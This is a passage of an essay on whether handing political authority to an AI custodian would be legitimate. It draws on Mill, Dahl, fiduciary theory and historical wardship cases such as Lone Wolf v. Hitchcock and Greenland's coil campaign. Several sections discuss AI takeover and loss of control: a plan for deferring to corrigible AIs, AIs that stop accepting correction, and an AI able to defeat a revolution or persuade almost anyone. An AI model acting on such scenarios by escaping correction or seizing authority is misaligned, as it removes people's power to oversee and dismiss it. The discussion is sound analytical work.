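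The political theorist Lea Ypi made the idea more exact in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013). She argued that colonial rule is wrong because it denies its subjects equal and reciprocal terms of political association, even if it respects their property and raises their incomes. The Allied occupation of western Germany after 1945, which the philosopher Anna Stilz has discussed, is a good test of this claim. If the Allies had governed well, protected everyone's rights and never left, most people would think they had wronged the Germans, even though Germans had recently governed themselves catastrophically.

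Ypi's argument concerns whether the terms of rule are equal, so it applies even if, as a handoverist might object, an AI trained on human writing is not a foreign power. A harder objection to answer is that independence often replaced foreign masters with local ones, so a people could gain self-rule while most of its members were still dominated.

Quezon answered this by adding that Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government. They did remove Ferdinand Marcos, though it took a mass uprising fourteen years after he declared martial law in 1972. This part of Quezon's case is about correcting errors, so it depends on results. It would count for less against a foreign ruler who reliably corrected his own mistakes.

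### The objections of November 2026

The recent critics of handover make moral objections that would apply even to a perfect AI. They also question whether anyone could build such an AI or keep people in charge of it.

Zhou makes the moral objection most directly. His daughter was about to be born, and he did not want her swept up in a future someone else had designed. He wrote "I do not consent" and argued that people should never yield control of their minds. He thinks a future worth building lets people perfect themselves, which they could not do if a machine solved all their problems. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or how people would remain useful to one another. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, she adds that AI is the first technology from Silicon Valley whose stated goal is to reduce human agency. Ball wants people to use AI to expand their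 own abilities. The Harvard Crimson reported that he rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" in the lecture on which his essay is based.

Zhou's main practical objection is that an AI would have no single human will to serve. Some AI researchers have hoped to align a machine with humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou thinks no person or society has one, because the wishes within each of them compete. Any permanent settlement would then create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. If he is right, the knowledge premise fails however intelligent the AI becomes. But he may overstate the point, since people with conflicting wishes still agree on some things, such as not wanting cholera.

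Teslo doubts that anyone could verify an AI's benevolence, and Ball denies that AI rule is inevitable. These objections are practical too. Ball adds that the industry lacks a positive vision of future institutions. Insiders dispute his account in opposite ways. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavowed the "silent consensus", while an OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied to critics that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle. In roon's view, organisations that work with machines have done so well that they all end up handing more of themselves over to the machines. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes people will simply choose to stay in charge, but it doesn't affect whether that choice would be right.

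Zhou would much prefer that nobody got the chance to give control to a machine, but if someone does, he hopes the machine will remember what people wrote and "hand the pen right back". Pettit would see people in that situation as being in the position of the slave, because they would recover their freedom only if the machine chose to return it.

### If self-rule meant mass death

The laboratory employee Teslo quoted preferred handover to everyone dying. Suppose he is right that those are the options, and millions of people would die if humanity kept ruling itself. Would custody still be wrong?

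A strict Kantian can say that refusing a custodian would be right even if people died as a result. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant defended the saying that justice should be done though the world perish, which he took to mean that rulers may not set aside rights for advantage. Few people would accept this answer if their own children were among the dead. It also does little for self-determination, since people lose that when they die.

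Sparrow concedes that people might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pet, but he calls this prospect "threat rather than promise". A traveller who gives his purse to a highwayman acts sensibly, but the highwayman still wrongs him. The comparison fits if AI companies create a danger from which only their own machines can save people, but it does not fit a natural plague, because there the AI would be a rescuer.

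Estlund argues that a rescuer can have authority over someone who has not agreed to it. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured after a plane crash, and he refuses. Because refusing would be wrong, Estlund reasons, the refusal has no force, and the passenger is under her authority as if he had agreed. Her authority covers only the rescue. The Roman republic similarly limited dictators appointed in an emergency to at most six months in office. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the office without that limit, and an AI with final authority could ignore a deadline more easily than either of them.

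Critics of custody can also question the forecast that self-rule would bring mass death. The end of British rule in India in 1947 brought mass killing, and estimates of the deaths during partition run from 200,000 to two million. But the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed perhaps two to three million. Anyone who makes the forecast also has to estimate the deaths under custody. This reply helps only if the forecast is uncertain.

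A handoverist can argue from ordinary deaths. Road crashes kill more than a million people every year, so if mass death can make custody acceptable, there is no need to wait for an emergency. The critics' best answer is that people can prevent many of these deaths without giving an AI final authority, through lower speed limits, safer roads and self-driving cars that they remain able to ban. Critics who answer this way accept that custody could be right where nothing less would save a very large number of people, and they then have to say roughly how large. They can still refuse custody when it offers only longer or more comfortable lives.

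## The case for temporary custody, and for self-rule as a safeguard

Two positions fall between approving of any custodian who gets good results and rejecting them all, and both judge custody by how it works. The first allows custody that has firm limits or will end, so someone who holds it may accept a custodian in an emergency but not for ever. According to the second, people need to rule themselves because custodians govern badly when their wards cannot stop them. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended the first for India and the second for England.

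### Mill on peoples he thought unready

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. But he made exceptions for children and for whole peoples he called barbarians. He thought a despot could legitimately rule such a people if he aimed at their improvement and achieved it. They would gain a right to liberty once they could improve through free and equal discussion. This kind of custody, which its defenders justify as temporary preparation for self-rule, is called *tutelage*. The idea later entered international law through the League of Nations mandates and United Nations trusteeships.

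Two years later, Mill applied it to the British Empire in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He thought Canada and Australia were ready for self-government and India was not. He considered British rule over India legitimate if it did more than any other available government to help Indians towards "a higher stage of improvement". Rulers who did not even aim at this were "selfish usurpers". In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he wrote that a people unready for self-government had only one right as a nation, which was to be treated in a way that would fit it for nationhood "at the earliest possible period".

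Mill joined the East India Company, which governed much of India, in 1823 at seventeen and worked in its London office until the Crown took over in 1858. He drafted dispatches to the Company's officials in India but never went there. He thought the Company was an unusually good custodian because its only duties were to the people it governed, although its shareholders' dividends came from Indian taxes.

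He thought the work was hard. Foreign rulers, he wrote, cannot tell from their own feelings how a law will affect their subjects, so they depend on local informants. They do not know whom to trust and tend to trust the most servile. He also expected little from supervision by Parliament. He considered accountability to the governed the best security for good government, but thought that answering to anyone else was as likely to do harm as good, because British settlers could get a hearing in London and most Indians could not.

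Mill held that representative government requires a people willing to accept it, willing and able to preserve it, and willing and able to perform the duties it imposes. He named no date and no independent judge, so the ruler decided when the people were ready to govern themselves. India, which Britain ruled when Mill wrote, became independent in 1947. An AI with no wish to keep power could still set the standard too high if it compared people's decisions with its own.

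### The ruler as trustee

A *fiduciary* is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, such as a trustee who invests an orphan's inheritance. The law imposes duties on the trustee even though the orphan never chose him, because he controls the money and the orphan cannot protect it.

The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent (2012) applied this reasoning to the state in *Sovereignty's Promise*. States coerce people who never agreed to obey them, but he argued that a state can have authority over those people as their fiduciary, provided it acts on their behalf. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle (2009) derived human rights from the same relationship. They argued that a state that assumes irresistible powers owes everyone under them equal security under the rule of law, and must not treat them as mere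 instruments or dominate them.

This theory may partly suit a custodial AI, which would also have irresistible power and might lack most people's consent. Leib and Galoob note in *Fiduciary Political Theory* that under such theories it matters how a ruler uses power, not only how the ruler got it. But a trustee also answers to a court, which can demand his accounts and dismiss him. John Locke, who described government as a trust in 1689, gave that role to the people, who could remove a legislature that betrayed them. If nobody could remove an AI, it might still behave like a good trustee, but its wards would have no remedy if it stopped.

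### The superintelligent parent

Kant used a loving father to illustrate despotism, but some people see a good parent as a model for AI. *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a superintelligence with a parent who helps a child become independent. The essay rejects the genie and the oracle as models because either might comply with a malicious or ill-informed request.

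In this picture, people hand over some power to trustworthy AIs, keep "crucial agency", and gain more of it as civilisation matures. The AIs let people make small mistakes, respect values that differ from their own, and gradually withdraw support as people become more competent. The writer also rejects the more familiar view of AI as humanity's child, because that view makes humanity's replacement seem natural.

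It is hard to say what would count as growing up for people in an AI's custody. Children usually catch up with their parents, and the law frees them at a fixed age whatever their parents think of their judgement. People might never catch up with a machine that kept improving, so if independence required them to match it, custody might never end. If they only had to run their affairs tolerably well, many societies could claim independence today, and it would be hard to justify putting them in custody at all.

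### Deferring to AI on urgent risks

Mill also accepted that a free people could give someone absolute power for a short time in extreme danger, as with Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene, but only if the dictator used all of that power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a comparable plan for AI. AIs would do nearly all the work of building safe successors, deal with dangers such as rival AI projects and biological weapons, and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the long-run choices that depend on values, including how to govern the Earth and how to use the resources of space.

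The plan requires the AIs to remain *corrigible*, meaning they would accept correction from some group of people or a human-run institution. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would begin with systems no more capable than top human experts, though perhaps more than thirty times as fast, because people can oversee and contain these more easily. Each generation would then make the next one wiser and better aligned. If the first generation were good enough, Redwood Research thinks the AIs would probably have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over them. The estimate doesn't include the chance that the first generation falls short. Redwood Research warns that deferring to AIs in a rush would be hugely risky, and it would much prefer to gain more time.

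Under what Redwood Research calls full deference, people would no longer be able to contain the AIs if the AIs turned out to want power for themselves. The AIs would then stay corrigible only as long as they were willing to accept correction. During that time people could overrule them, so they would not be custodians, but nobody could make them accept correction again if they stopped. The plan therefore needs the goodwill premise, even though it leaves the largest questions to people.

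Urgent decisions would also be hard to separate from long-run ones. To contain outside threats, the AIs might have to stay ahead of rivals in industrial and military power, and whoever holds that power has already settled much of how the Earth will be governed.

### Mill's attack on the good despot

In Chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill responds to a common English saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argues that a good despot would need to know in detail what every branch of government was doing in every district, yet would have only twenty-four hours a day, like any labourer. An AI could escape this limit by running many copies of itself.

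Mill then supposed that somebody had solved the problem, and asked what would become of the people under "one man of superhuman mental activity". He argued that few people think about public questions when their thoughts can have no effect. They would go on managing their households, and some might study science, but most would stop caring about their country once they had nothing to do for it. He thought a mild despot could do more damage than a harsh one, and that the rule of Augustus had left the Romans without enough spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

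This objection does not depend on any failing in the ruler, so a better ruler would not remove it. It could even be stronger against an AI, which might leave people less to do than Augustus did. But Mill's evidence for it is weak. He contrasted the Greek cities with Persian provinces, and Holland and England with France before the Revolution. Those free states also differed from their rivals in trade and geography, and as he admitted, only some of their inhabitants enjoyed their freedom. He also relied on crude generalisations about the passivity of "Orientals". A handoverist could add that people can lead active lives in science, sport or business without taking part in government.

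Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press and elected councils but keeps the final word. The "Kemalist AI" that leaves daily government to people would be in much the same position. Sooner or later, Mill argued, public opinion turns against some policy. If the despot gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must suppress the opposition or face a conflict he will eventually lose. The prediction that he will lose assumes he is human, because a human ruler needs soldiers and tax collectors, who may side with the public. An AI that controlled its own machines might not need anyone's cooperation.

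Mill's other argument is that each person is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests. He did not assume that rulers are selfish. In 1861 most British working men had no vote, and Mill thought Parliament sincerely wanted to help them but that hardly any member looked at a question as a working man would. He doubted that a single leading member of either House saw any merit in the strikers' side of a labour dispute, and he thought the debate would be much less superficial if strikers could be heard there.

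An AI would not share the social circle of Victorian employers, and it could interview every striker in the country, so the argument depends partly on the narrow experience of human rulers. But people often work out what they want by arguing over decisions they expect to influence. If wards had stopped following public affairs, an AI might learn little by asking for their opinions.

Mill's two positions are hard to combine. If despotism makes people passive, it prepares them poorly for self-government. He directed his harshest criticism at despotism in countries "at all advanced in civilization", and he accepted that a despot could educate his people. But he also believed that any real education would eventually make them demand control of their own affairs, and he noted that the Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. If tutelage succeeded, the wards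 would therefore want to end it, perhaps before their custodian thought they were ready.

### Dahl on guardianship

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used Plato's word *guardianship* for rule by people with superior knowledge and virtue, and he took the idea seriously as democracy's main rival. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) devotes one chapter to guardianship and another to criticising it. Dahl had already tested the idea on nuclear weapons, where the need for experts seemed greatest. He did so in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile during Pinochet's dictatorship.

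*On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) argues against the common comparison between rulers and doctors. A patient may follow a doctor's advice on almost everything and still keep the power to refuse treatment, whereas the people could take back the authority guardians would hold only by revolution. This objection applies to any custodian with final authority, and it is more serious for an AI that could defeat a revolution.

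Dahl also argued that technical knowledge cannot settle political questions. One such question is whether a country whose cities have been destroyed should destroy the enemy's cities in return. American Catholic bishops condemned such retaliation in 1983, and a missile expert has no special ability to judge whether they were right.

Judgements about risk raise the same problem. In an example that Dahl took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but when researchers describe the same options in different words, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

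An AI might answer consistently, but it would still have to decide how much risk to take. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so calculating more accurately would not show which is right. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that an AI might discover the correct attitude to risk, as he expects it to discover other moral truths. If there is no such truth, or if it depends on what the people at risk are willing to accept, the AI would need to learn from them how much risk they accept.

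Some of Dahl's other evidence concerns ordinary human error. After the United States fitted several warheads to each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder, as critics had warned. A former White House official reported that no president could open the briefcase containing the nuclear launch codes, because only a few military staff knew the combination. Better foresight and more careful organisation would have prevented both mistakes, and an AI might be better at both.

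Corruption is the failing on Dahl's list that depends most on human motives. He expected even wise guardians to become despots within a few years or generations, as they promoted their relatives, took their subjects' wealth and silenced critics. An AI would have no relatives to promote, so this history is weaker evidence about machines than about officials. Dahl also observed that powerful rulers receive distorted information from the people who report to them. An AI could replace many of those people with sensors, but wards who depended on it would still have a reason to give whatever answers they thought would get them better treatment.

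He then asked who would choose the first guardians, who would choose their successors, and how anyone would dismiss the bad ones. With AI, fallible people would have to choose the first guardians, and perhaps the AI itself would choose the later ones. Dahl added that a people can learn from its mistakes, and that guardianship would take away that chance. As with Mill's point about passivity, that loss would occur even if the guardian never made a mistake.

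Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, questions the moral case for universal suffrage because some people have more of the skills and virtues needed to govern than others. Dahl's conclusion allows for such differences. He claimed only that no adults are so clearly better qualified that they should have complete and final authority. A superintelligence could be the first candidate that is so much better qualified than everyone else. Dahl's argument from competence would then fail, and his case would have to rest on people's need to learn and their inability to dismiss a bad ruler.

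Dahl thought caution favoured democracy, because a flawed democracy is a misfortune for its people but a flawed dictatorship is abominable. Handoverists can reason the same way if they believe that human rule over very powerful technology could end in extinction. Caution alone cannot settle the disagreement, which is then about which worst case is more likely.

### The shortage of alternatives

Both middle positions need an arrangement in which people can use AI's abilities and still take back the authority they give it. In December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the only sound alternative to a handover was not to build superintelligence. If he was right, nobody had yet found such an arrangement. He does not object to ordinary delegation, and said that Claude was making decisions for him in a coding session as he wrote. He complains that most AI companies and their leaders know people do not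 want a handover but have no better plan, and that they talk vaguely about democracy and hope people and wiser AIs will work something out together.

Boaz Barak's plan for human control, the most detailed alternative Mowshowitz discussed, also needs aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present course. Mowshowitz also mentioned a more modest proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports could help officials notice when delegating work to AIs was turning into handing over control, but officials would still need the power to stop it.

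Mowshowitz has judged only the plans he knows about, so someone may yet find a better one, which he says he would welcome. Not building superintelligence is also difficult, because every company and country able to build it would have to hold back. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own.

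## Whether wards were asked, and whether they could refuse

The minimum check a ward can have on a custodian is the power to refuse a single decision. Custodians have often asked for agreement, sometimes in writing and before witnesses. Two well-documented cases, the sale of Kiowa and Comanche land in Oklahoma and the fitting of contraceptive coils to women and girls in Greenland, show what happened when wards refused, or would have refused if properly asked. They suggest that custodians seek consent when they expect to get it and proceed without it when wards refuse, a pattern that other cases can test.

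### How American tribes became wards

The Cherokee had a government and a written constitution when Georgia extended its laws over their territory. They asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop the state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the tribes were "domestic dependent nations" whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". The Cherokee therefore did not qualify as a foreign nation, which they had to be to bring the suit directly to the Court, and they lost without a ruling on their complaint. Marshall also wrote that the United States claimed title to the tribes' land "independent of their will".

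An ordinary guardian answers to a judge, but when the Supreme Court compared the Cherokee to a ward in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the comparison helped keep them out of court. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the justices ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson wanted the Cherokee gone. In 1835 federal officials got a removal treaty from a small faction. The Senate ratified it even though the elected Cherokee government had rejected it, and thousands died after soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west in 1838.

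By 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court had dropped the word "resembles" and called the tribes "the wards of the nation". It reasoned that the tribes' weakness gave the government a duty to protect them, and that this duty gave it power over them. The Court admitted that the government had largely caused that weakness. On that reasoning, a guardian gains authority by weakening the ward. The Court relied on the passage again in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), where it had to decide whether a ward's refusal could bind its guardian.

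### A promise to ask

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 set aside a reservation for the Kiowa and Comanche, and a separate treaty brought in a group of Apache. In Article 12 of the first treaty, the United States gave its wards a veto over any later sale of the land they held in common. No sale would be valid unless at least three-fourths of the adult men living there signed.

In 1892 three federal commissioners, led by David Jerome, came to buy most of the reservation. Each member of the tribes would get a plot. The government would pay two million dollars for the rest, with money set aside for the tribes in accounts it controlled, and would open about 2.15 million usable acres to settlers. The commissioners collected 456 signatures. The Indian agent, the government's local official, certified that the tribes had 562 adult men. By that count, the signatures amounted to 81 per cent. The Jerome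 Agreement also gave land to several "friends of the Indians", including an army officer and the Indian agent.

The tribes soon protested that the interpreters had misrepresented the terms and that too few men had signed. In January 1899 the Senate asked whether three-fourths of the men had signed. The Secretary of the Interior replied that his department had no census for 1892, but a payment roll from early 1893 listed 725 men over eighteen, of whom 639 were at least twenty-one. The agreement was 87 signatures short if men under twenty-one counted and 23 short if they did not.

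The Senate let that bill lapse. In October 1899 the tribes held a council, with 571 men reportedly present, and petitioned Congress not to carry out the agreement. They explained that the climate made crops unreliable and that anyone living there would have to depend on cattle. If they could not keep the reservation, they wanted a new treaty that gave them enough grazing land to live off their herds. Papers sent with the petition showed that the reservation had only about thirty acres of farmland per person.

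A House committee then attached the agreement to a bill about another reservation, Fort Hall in Idaho, and left the bill's title unchanged. Congress passed it in June 1900. Lawmakers took some notice of the objections. They added 480,000 acres of common pasture, dropped the rule that half of each plot should be farmland, and removed the gifts to the agent and the officer. They did not ask the tribes to agree to the new terms.

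### The presumption of good faith

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued in June 1901, and a council of the three tribes voted to fight the law. The suit added a charge about the price: the interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre for the surplus land, when the agreement gave only a dollar. The president opened the land to settlers that August, while the appeal was still pending. When the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in January 1903, nobody dissented. Justice Edward White did not claim that enough men had signed or that they had understood the terms. He reasoned that neither question mattered:

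1. The tribes depend on the United States, and Congress has authority over their care and protection.
2. If the treaty's veto were binding, Congress could not act in an emergency when the tribes withheld their assent.
3. Congress may therefore break an Indian treaty, and will presumably do so only when the interests of the country and of the Indians justify it.
4. The Court must presume that Congress acted in "perfect good faith".
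5. Claims of fraud, missing signatures and altered terms are therefore matters for Congress, and anyone it has injured must ask Congress for relief.

Nobody had shown an emergency. The possibility of one was enough to justify the power, and the presumption of good faith meant Congress did not have to prove that it had used the power properly. White added that judges could not question lawmakers' motives anyway, so no evidence could have overturned the presumption. He called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of the wards' property. A private guardian who sold a ward's farm in breach of a written promise would have had to defend the price to a judge.

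The Court had in effect made the goodwill premise a rule of law, though there were reasons to doubt that premise. According to the Kansas Historical Society's *Kiowa*, thousands of settlers had already moved illegally onto Kiowa land and taken its stone, timber and minerals, and small towns were growing along a new railway. The ruling still stands, although later decisions have limited Congress's power over tribal property, as EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes.

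### Contraceptive coils in Greenland

Denmark ended Greenland's colonial status in 1953 but ran its health service until the end of 1991. By the early 1960s, Danish officials were worried about the birth rate, especially among young unmarried mothers. Births outside marriage had risen from 158 in 1948 to 530 in 1962. The official inquiry for the Danish and Greenlandic governments, *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), found that the stated reasons for promoting contraception were about welfare. In a 1965 paper for the Greenland Council, a group of Greenlandic and Danish politicians who advised the Danish minister, officials wrote that they wanted every pregnancy to be wished for and couples to have as many children as they chose. They expressly denied an economic motive, although by the end of the decade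 politicians and officials were talking more openly about unemployment and population size.

The officials wrote in a draft of the paper that Greenlanders, apart from some women's organisations, seemed to have no interest in family planning. They cut the sentence after someone pointed out that a visiting gynaecologist had reported great interest, though Jensen and colleagues suspect she meant interest among health workers. The final paper contained almost nothing about what Greenlanders wanted. The officials also knew of a survey in which 56 per cent of unmarried mothers lived with their families. They took this as a sign that the women could not cope rather than as another way of bringing up children.

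The coil is a device that a doctor places in the womb to prevent pregnancy, and it can work for years. Doctors favoured it partly because they doubted that Greenlandic women would take a daily pill reliably. The authorities approved it for general use in 1968, and by the end of 1970 doctors had fitted at least 4,070 women with it, about half of all Greenland-born women of childbearing age. The fertility rate fell from 7.4 children per woman in 1964 to 2.4 in 1975, though a rise in abortions contributed.

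The figure of 4,070 includes women who wanted a coil. The inquiry did not establish how many women received coils without information or consent, although International IDEA's *Prime Minister apologizes for past forced contraception policy in Greenland* (2025) attributes an estimate of 4,500 to it. The inquiry collected accounts from 354 women, who described 453 occasions on which they received a coil or a contraceptive injection. The woman clearly consented on 55 of these occasions and had refused or had not agreed on 330. For the other 68, the accounts do not make clear whether she consented. Women with a grievance had more reason to come forward, so these proportions cannot be applied to Greenland as a whole.

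They do fit what doctors wrote at the time. Officially the coil was voluntary, with leaflets in Danish and Greenlandic. But Jens Misfeldt, who later became Greenland's chief medical officer, wrote in 1977 that doctors had "energetically" offered it to every fertile woman who came into contact with the health service, and that few new mothers had left hospital without one. The legal standard for consent was so low that a patient could agree just by lying down on the examination couch.

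Some women refused. One who was pregnant again after at least seven pregnancies told a travelling doctor that contraception was none of his business, since he would not be supporting the children. Another wanted a baby and had her coil removed, and the doctor noted that he had granted her wish because she had only one child. Girls in school hostels had much less chance to object. Staff sent some to hospital without telling them why, and several had never had sex. One woman, fitted with a coil at fifteen, found out she had it only when she saw a doctor about heavy bleeding. A few reported physical force, or threats that the police would fetch them.

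Officials heard that women were reluctant to have a coil fitted and treated this as an obstacle. In December 1969 the chief medical officer told the ministry that women rarely asked for one, though a number accepted it when a doctor proposed it. The next year a member of the Greenland Council said it would be desirable to solve "this problem".

In the small East Greenland town of Ittoqqortoormiit, births fell from about twenty a year to five in 1969 and seven in 1970. A visiting official declared family planning solved there, but admitted he could not tell how the doctor had won over the young girls. In 1972 local councillors complained to another delegation. One said that women had received contraceptive coils without a proper explanation, and another that girls did not realise they could ask the doctor to remove them. The chairman, however, passed on complaints from mothers of large families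 that the coil had come too late. The delegation's report reduced the objections to a remark that some councillors found the practice "a little too active". Nobody investigated then, or in 1978, when the Greenlandic politician Miké Siegstad told a Danish newspaper that doctors had exploited their authority and the language barrier.

Greenland therefore only partly fits the proposed pattern. Congress overrode a clear refusal, whereas Danish officials seldom had to because they had set up no procedure for recording one.

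### Apology and compensation

The two governments agreed to an inquiry in 2022, after a Greenlandic newspaper and a Danish podcast had publicised women's accounts. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the Danish state had probably known enough at the time to have a duty to investigate the practice. Both governments apologised in August 2025, shortly before the report came out (Associated Press, 2025). The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised again in Nuuk on 24 September. Uullat Bach, one of 143 women who had sued the Danish state, called the apology "not enough", according to genderED's *A Framework for Understanding Reproductive Oppression in Kalaallit Nunaat (Greenland)*.

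On 27 August 2026 the Danish parliament voted by a large majority to pay each affected woman 300,000 kroner, about $46,500 (B.T., *Folketinget vedtager godtgørelse til grønlandske kvinder som fik opsat spiral*, 2026). By 5 November more than 1,000 women had applied, and 314 had received an award (B.T., *14 grønlandske kvinder har fået afslag på godtgørelse i spiralsag*, 2026). The authorities had rejected fourteen applications, eleven of them from women who had already received the same sum in a settlement of the lawsuit. The other three concerned events after 1991, because the practice had continued for a time under self-government, in Greenland's own health service. Women can apply until September 2028.

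The day after the vote, and 54 years after the councillors in Ittoqqortoormiit complained, Greenland's government released two expert reports on whether the campaign was genocide. One report found no evidence of intent to destroy the population. The other, the only one the government accepted, left the question open, To Vima reported.

### Refusals that custodians accepted

Custodians have sometimes accepted a refusal. The Sioux had a treaty with the same three-fourths rule as the Kiowa. Congress ignored the rule in 1877 and took the Black Hills with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. But when commissioners asked the Sioux in 1888 to give up some nine million acres at 50 cents an acre, most of the men refused to sign, and the government did not take the land. Because of that refusal, a second commission offered up to $1.25 an acre in 1889. It put heavy pressure on the men and collected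 enough signatures.

After the *Lone Wolf* decision, Congress no longer needed the signatures that the treaty required from three-fourths of the men. In 1904 it opened part of the Rosebud Sioux reservation to settlers although fewer had agreed. The treaty's rule had not changed since 1888, which suggests that the wards' power to refuse had depended on their custodian's doubt that it could overrule them.

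The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 provides a clearer counterexample. It offered tribes new powers of self-government and let them vote on whether it should apply to them. More than seventy tribes voted no, including the Navajo, and the government accepted the results. Many Navajo voted against the act because they were angry about a federal programme that was cutting their herds of sheep and goats to prevent erosion. They had no vote on that programme, and officials continued it after the act was rejected.

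In 1971, the district doctor in Tasiilaq, East Greenland's largest town, reported "rather massive resistance" to the coil. Because people refused by staying away, the campaign never fully took hold there. The local council, with Greenland Council members present, still resolved to promote family planning as much as possible.

These cases show that the pattern is only a tendency. Custodians accepted a refusal when a law required them to count the votes, or when they could wait and make a better offer. They were less willing to do so once they had decided on the outcome. In 1946, for example, an American officer asked the people of Bikini Atoll to leave their home after the US government had already decided to hold nuclear tests there.

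### What the wards knew

The Kiowa and Comanche knew that their land suited cattle better than crops. Congress learned this from their petition and added the common pasture, which shows that a custodian can learn from wards who have no veto. But in 1906 Congress opened the common pasture to settlers too. It already knew what the tribes needed, so it failed them because it lacked goodwill, not knowledge.

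Danish officials missed things they could easily have found out. A doctor who had asked a thirteen-year-old whether she was having sex might have learned that she did not need a coil. The officials were right that many women wanted fewer children, but they could not tell from this whether a particular patient was one of them. A patient machine that spoke Greenlandic would probably have made fewer of these mistakes. To that extent, the case is evidence against careless custodians more than against the knowledge premise.

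A veto also protects wards when information never reaches senior officials. A single travel report greatly softened the complaints from Ittoqqortoormiit. If doctors had needed a woman's signature for each coil, after a conversation in her own language, her refusal would have stopped the procedure whether or not anybody in Copenhagen heard of it. However, signatures help only if they are counted honestly, and an official who stood to gain land counted those for the Jerome Agreement.

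Greenland also bears on the value premise. Mothers of large families welcomed the coil and wished they had had it sooner. genderED reports that many women who had not agreed to it describe the fitting as a sexual assault. Both groups could have had the same device fitted in the same way, so whether the coil benefited a woman at all depended partly on whether she had chosen it.

A defender of the value premise can rightly answer that in many of the accounts, much of the suffering came from pain, infections and infertility, which a more skilful custodian would have prevented. But women also told the inquiry they felt ashamed at having been given a coil they had never asked for, and better medicine would not have prevented that. A custodian might avoid the shame by persuading everyone first, but if it could talk almost anyone into anything, as a very capable AI might, their agreement would be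 weak evidence of what they wanted.

Agreement is equally hard to interpret when it comes after the decision. In 1901 the Secretary of the Interior told the court that all but twelve members of the three tribes had accepted their plots, Lone Wolf included. Lone Wolf swore that he had not. The law had already broken up the reservation, and a family that refused its plot would not have got the old land back.

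## What custodians knew about wards, and what wards could find out

Families received plots on the old Kiowa reservation, but the federal government held the land in trust, approved the tenants and collected the rent. An owner who wondered whether she was getting all of the rent had to ask the government, which sent owners no regular statements for about a century.

Money is a useful test of how information moves between custodian and ward, because anyone with the receipts can check a sum. The United States managed large amounts of income from Indian land, and the Australian state of Queensland took charge of large amounts of Aboriginal workers' wages. Both lost track of much that they needed to know about their wards' affairs, and the wards could find out even less about what the custodian was doing with their money.

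### Rent from Indian land

Starting in 1887, Congress broke up many reservations into plots of up to 160 acres, which the government held in trust for individual owners. Congress meant each trust to last 25 years, but in 1934 it extended them indefinitely. Owners needed the government's consent to lease or sell their land, and still do. Their rent, along with payments for oil, timber and grazing, went into Individual Indian Money accounts run by the Interior Department's Bureau of Indian Affairs.

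A tenant paid the Bureau or, for oil and gas, another office of the department. Staff looked up who owned the land, divided the payment among the owners' accounts and usually sent a cheque once an account held $15. This work became harder with each generation, because heirs inherited shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces of it. If the first owner and every heir leave four children, a plot has 64 owners after three generations. If a rancher rents it for $800 a year, each owner should get $12.50. Some real plots have more than a thousand owners.

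Staff also had to know what tenants owed. In *Cobell v. Kempthorne* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that until 2005 the department had no system for following up unpaid rent and relied on something like an honour system. Regional offices kept records in different ways. Archive centres routinely destroyed most trust documents after six years, until the department told them to stop in 1995, and some of the surviving papers lay in flooded, rat-infested storerooms. The department did not have current addresses for many account holders.

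Officials at the Bureau of Indian Affairs had plenty of warning. The first independent audit, in 1988, found the accounting systems unreliable. *Misplaced Trust*, a 1992 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, cited scores of earlier reports of serious problems. Congress had told the Bureau five times not to transfer the work to a commercial bank, but the Bureau kept trying, and gave a $5,000 management excellence award to an employee who had helped design the failed plan. The committee noticed that reform picked up shortly before the Bureau's head had to testify and stopped soon afterwards.

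GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, reported in 1992 that the Bureau had suspended its checks of individual accounts because they often cost more than the accounts contained. The Bureau did try to check its tribal accounts. According to GAO's *Financial Management*, that effort also fell short because the Bureau did not know about all of its own leases, so it could not tell how much money it should have received.

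### The Cobell case

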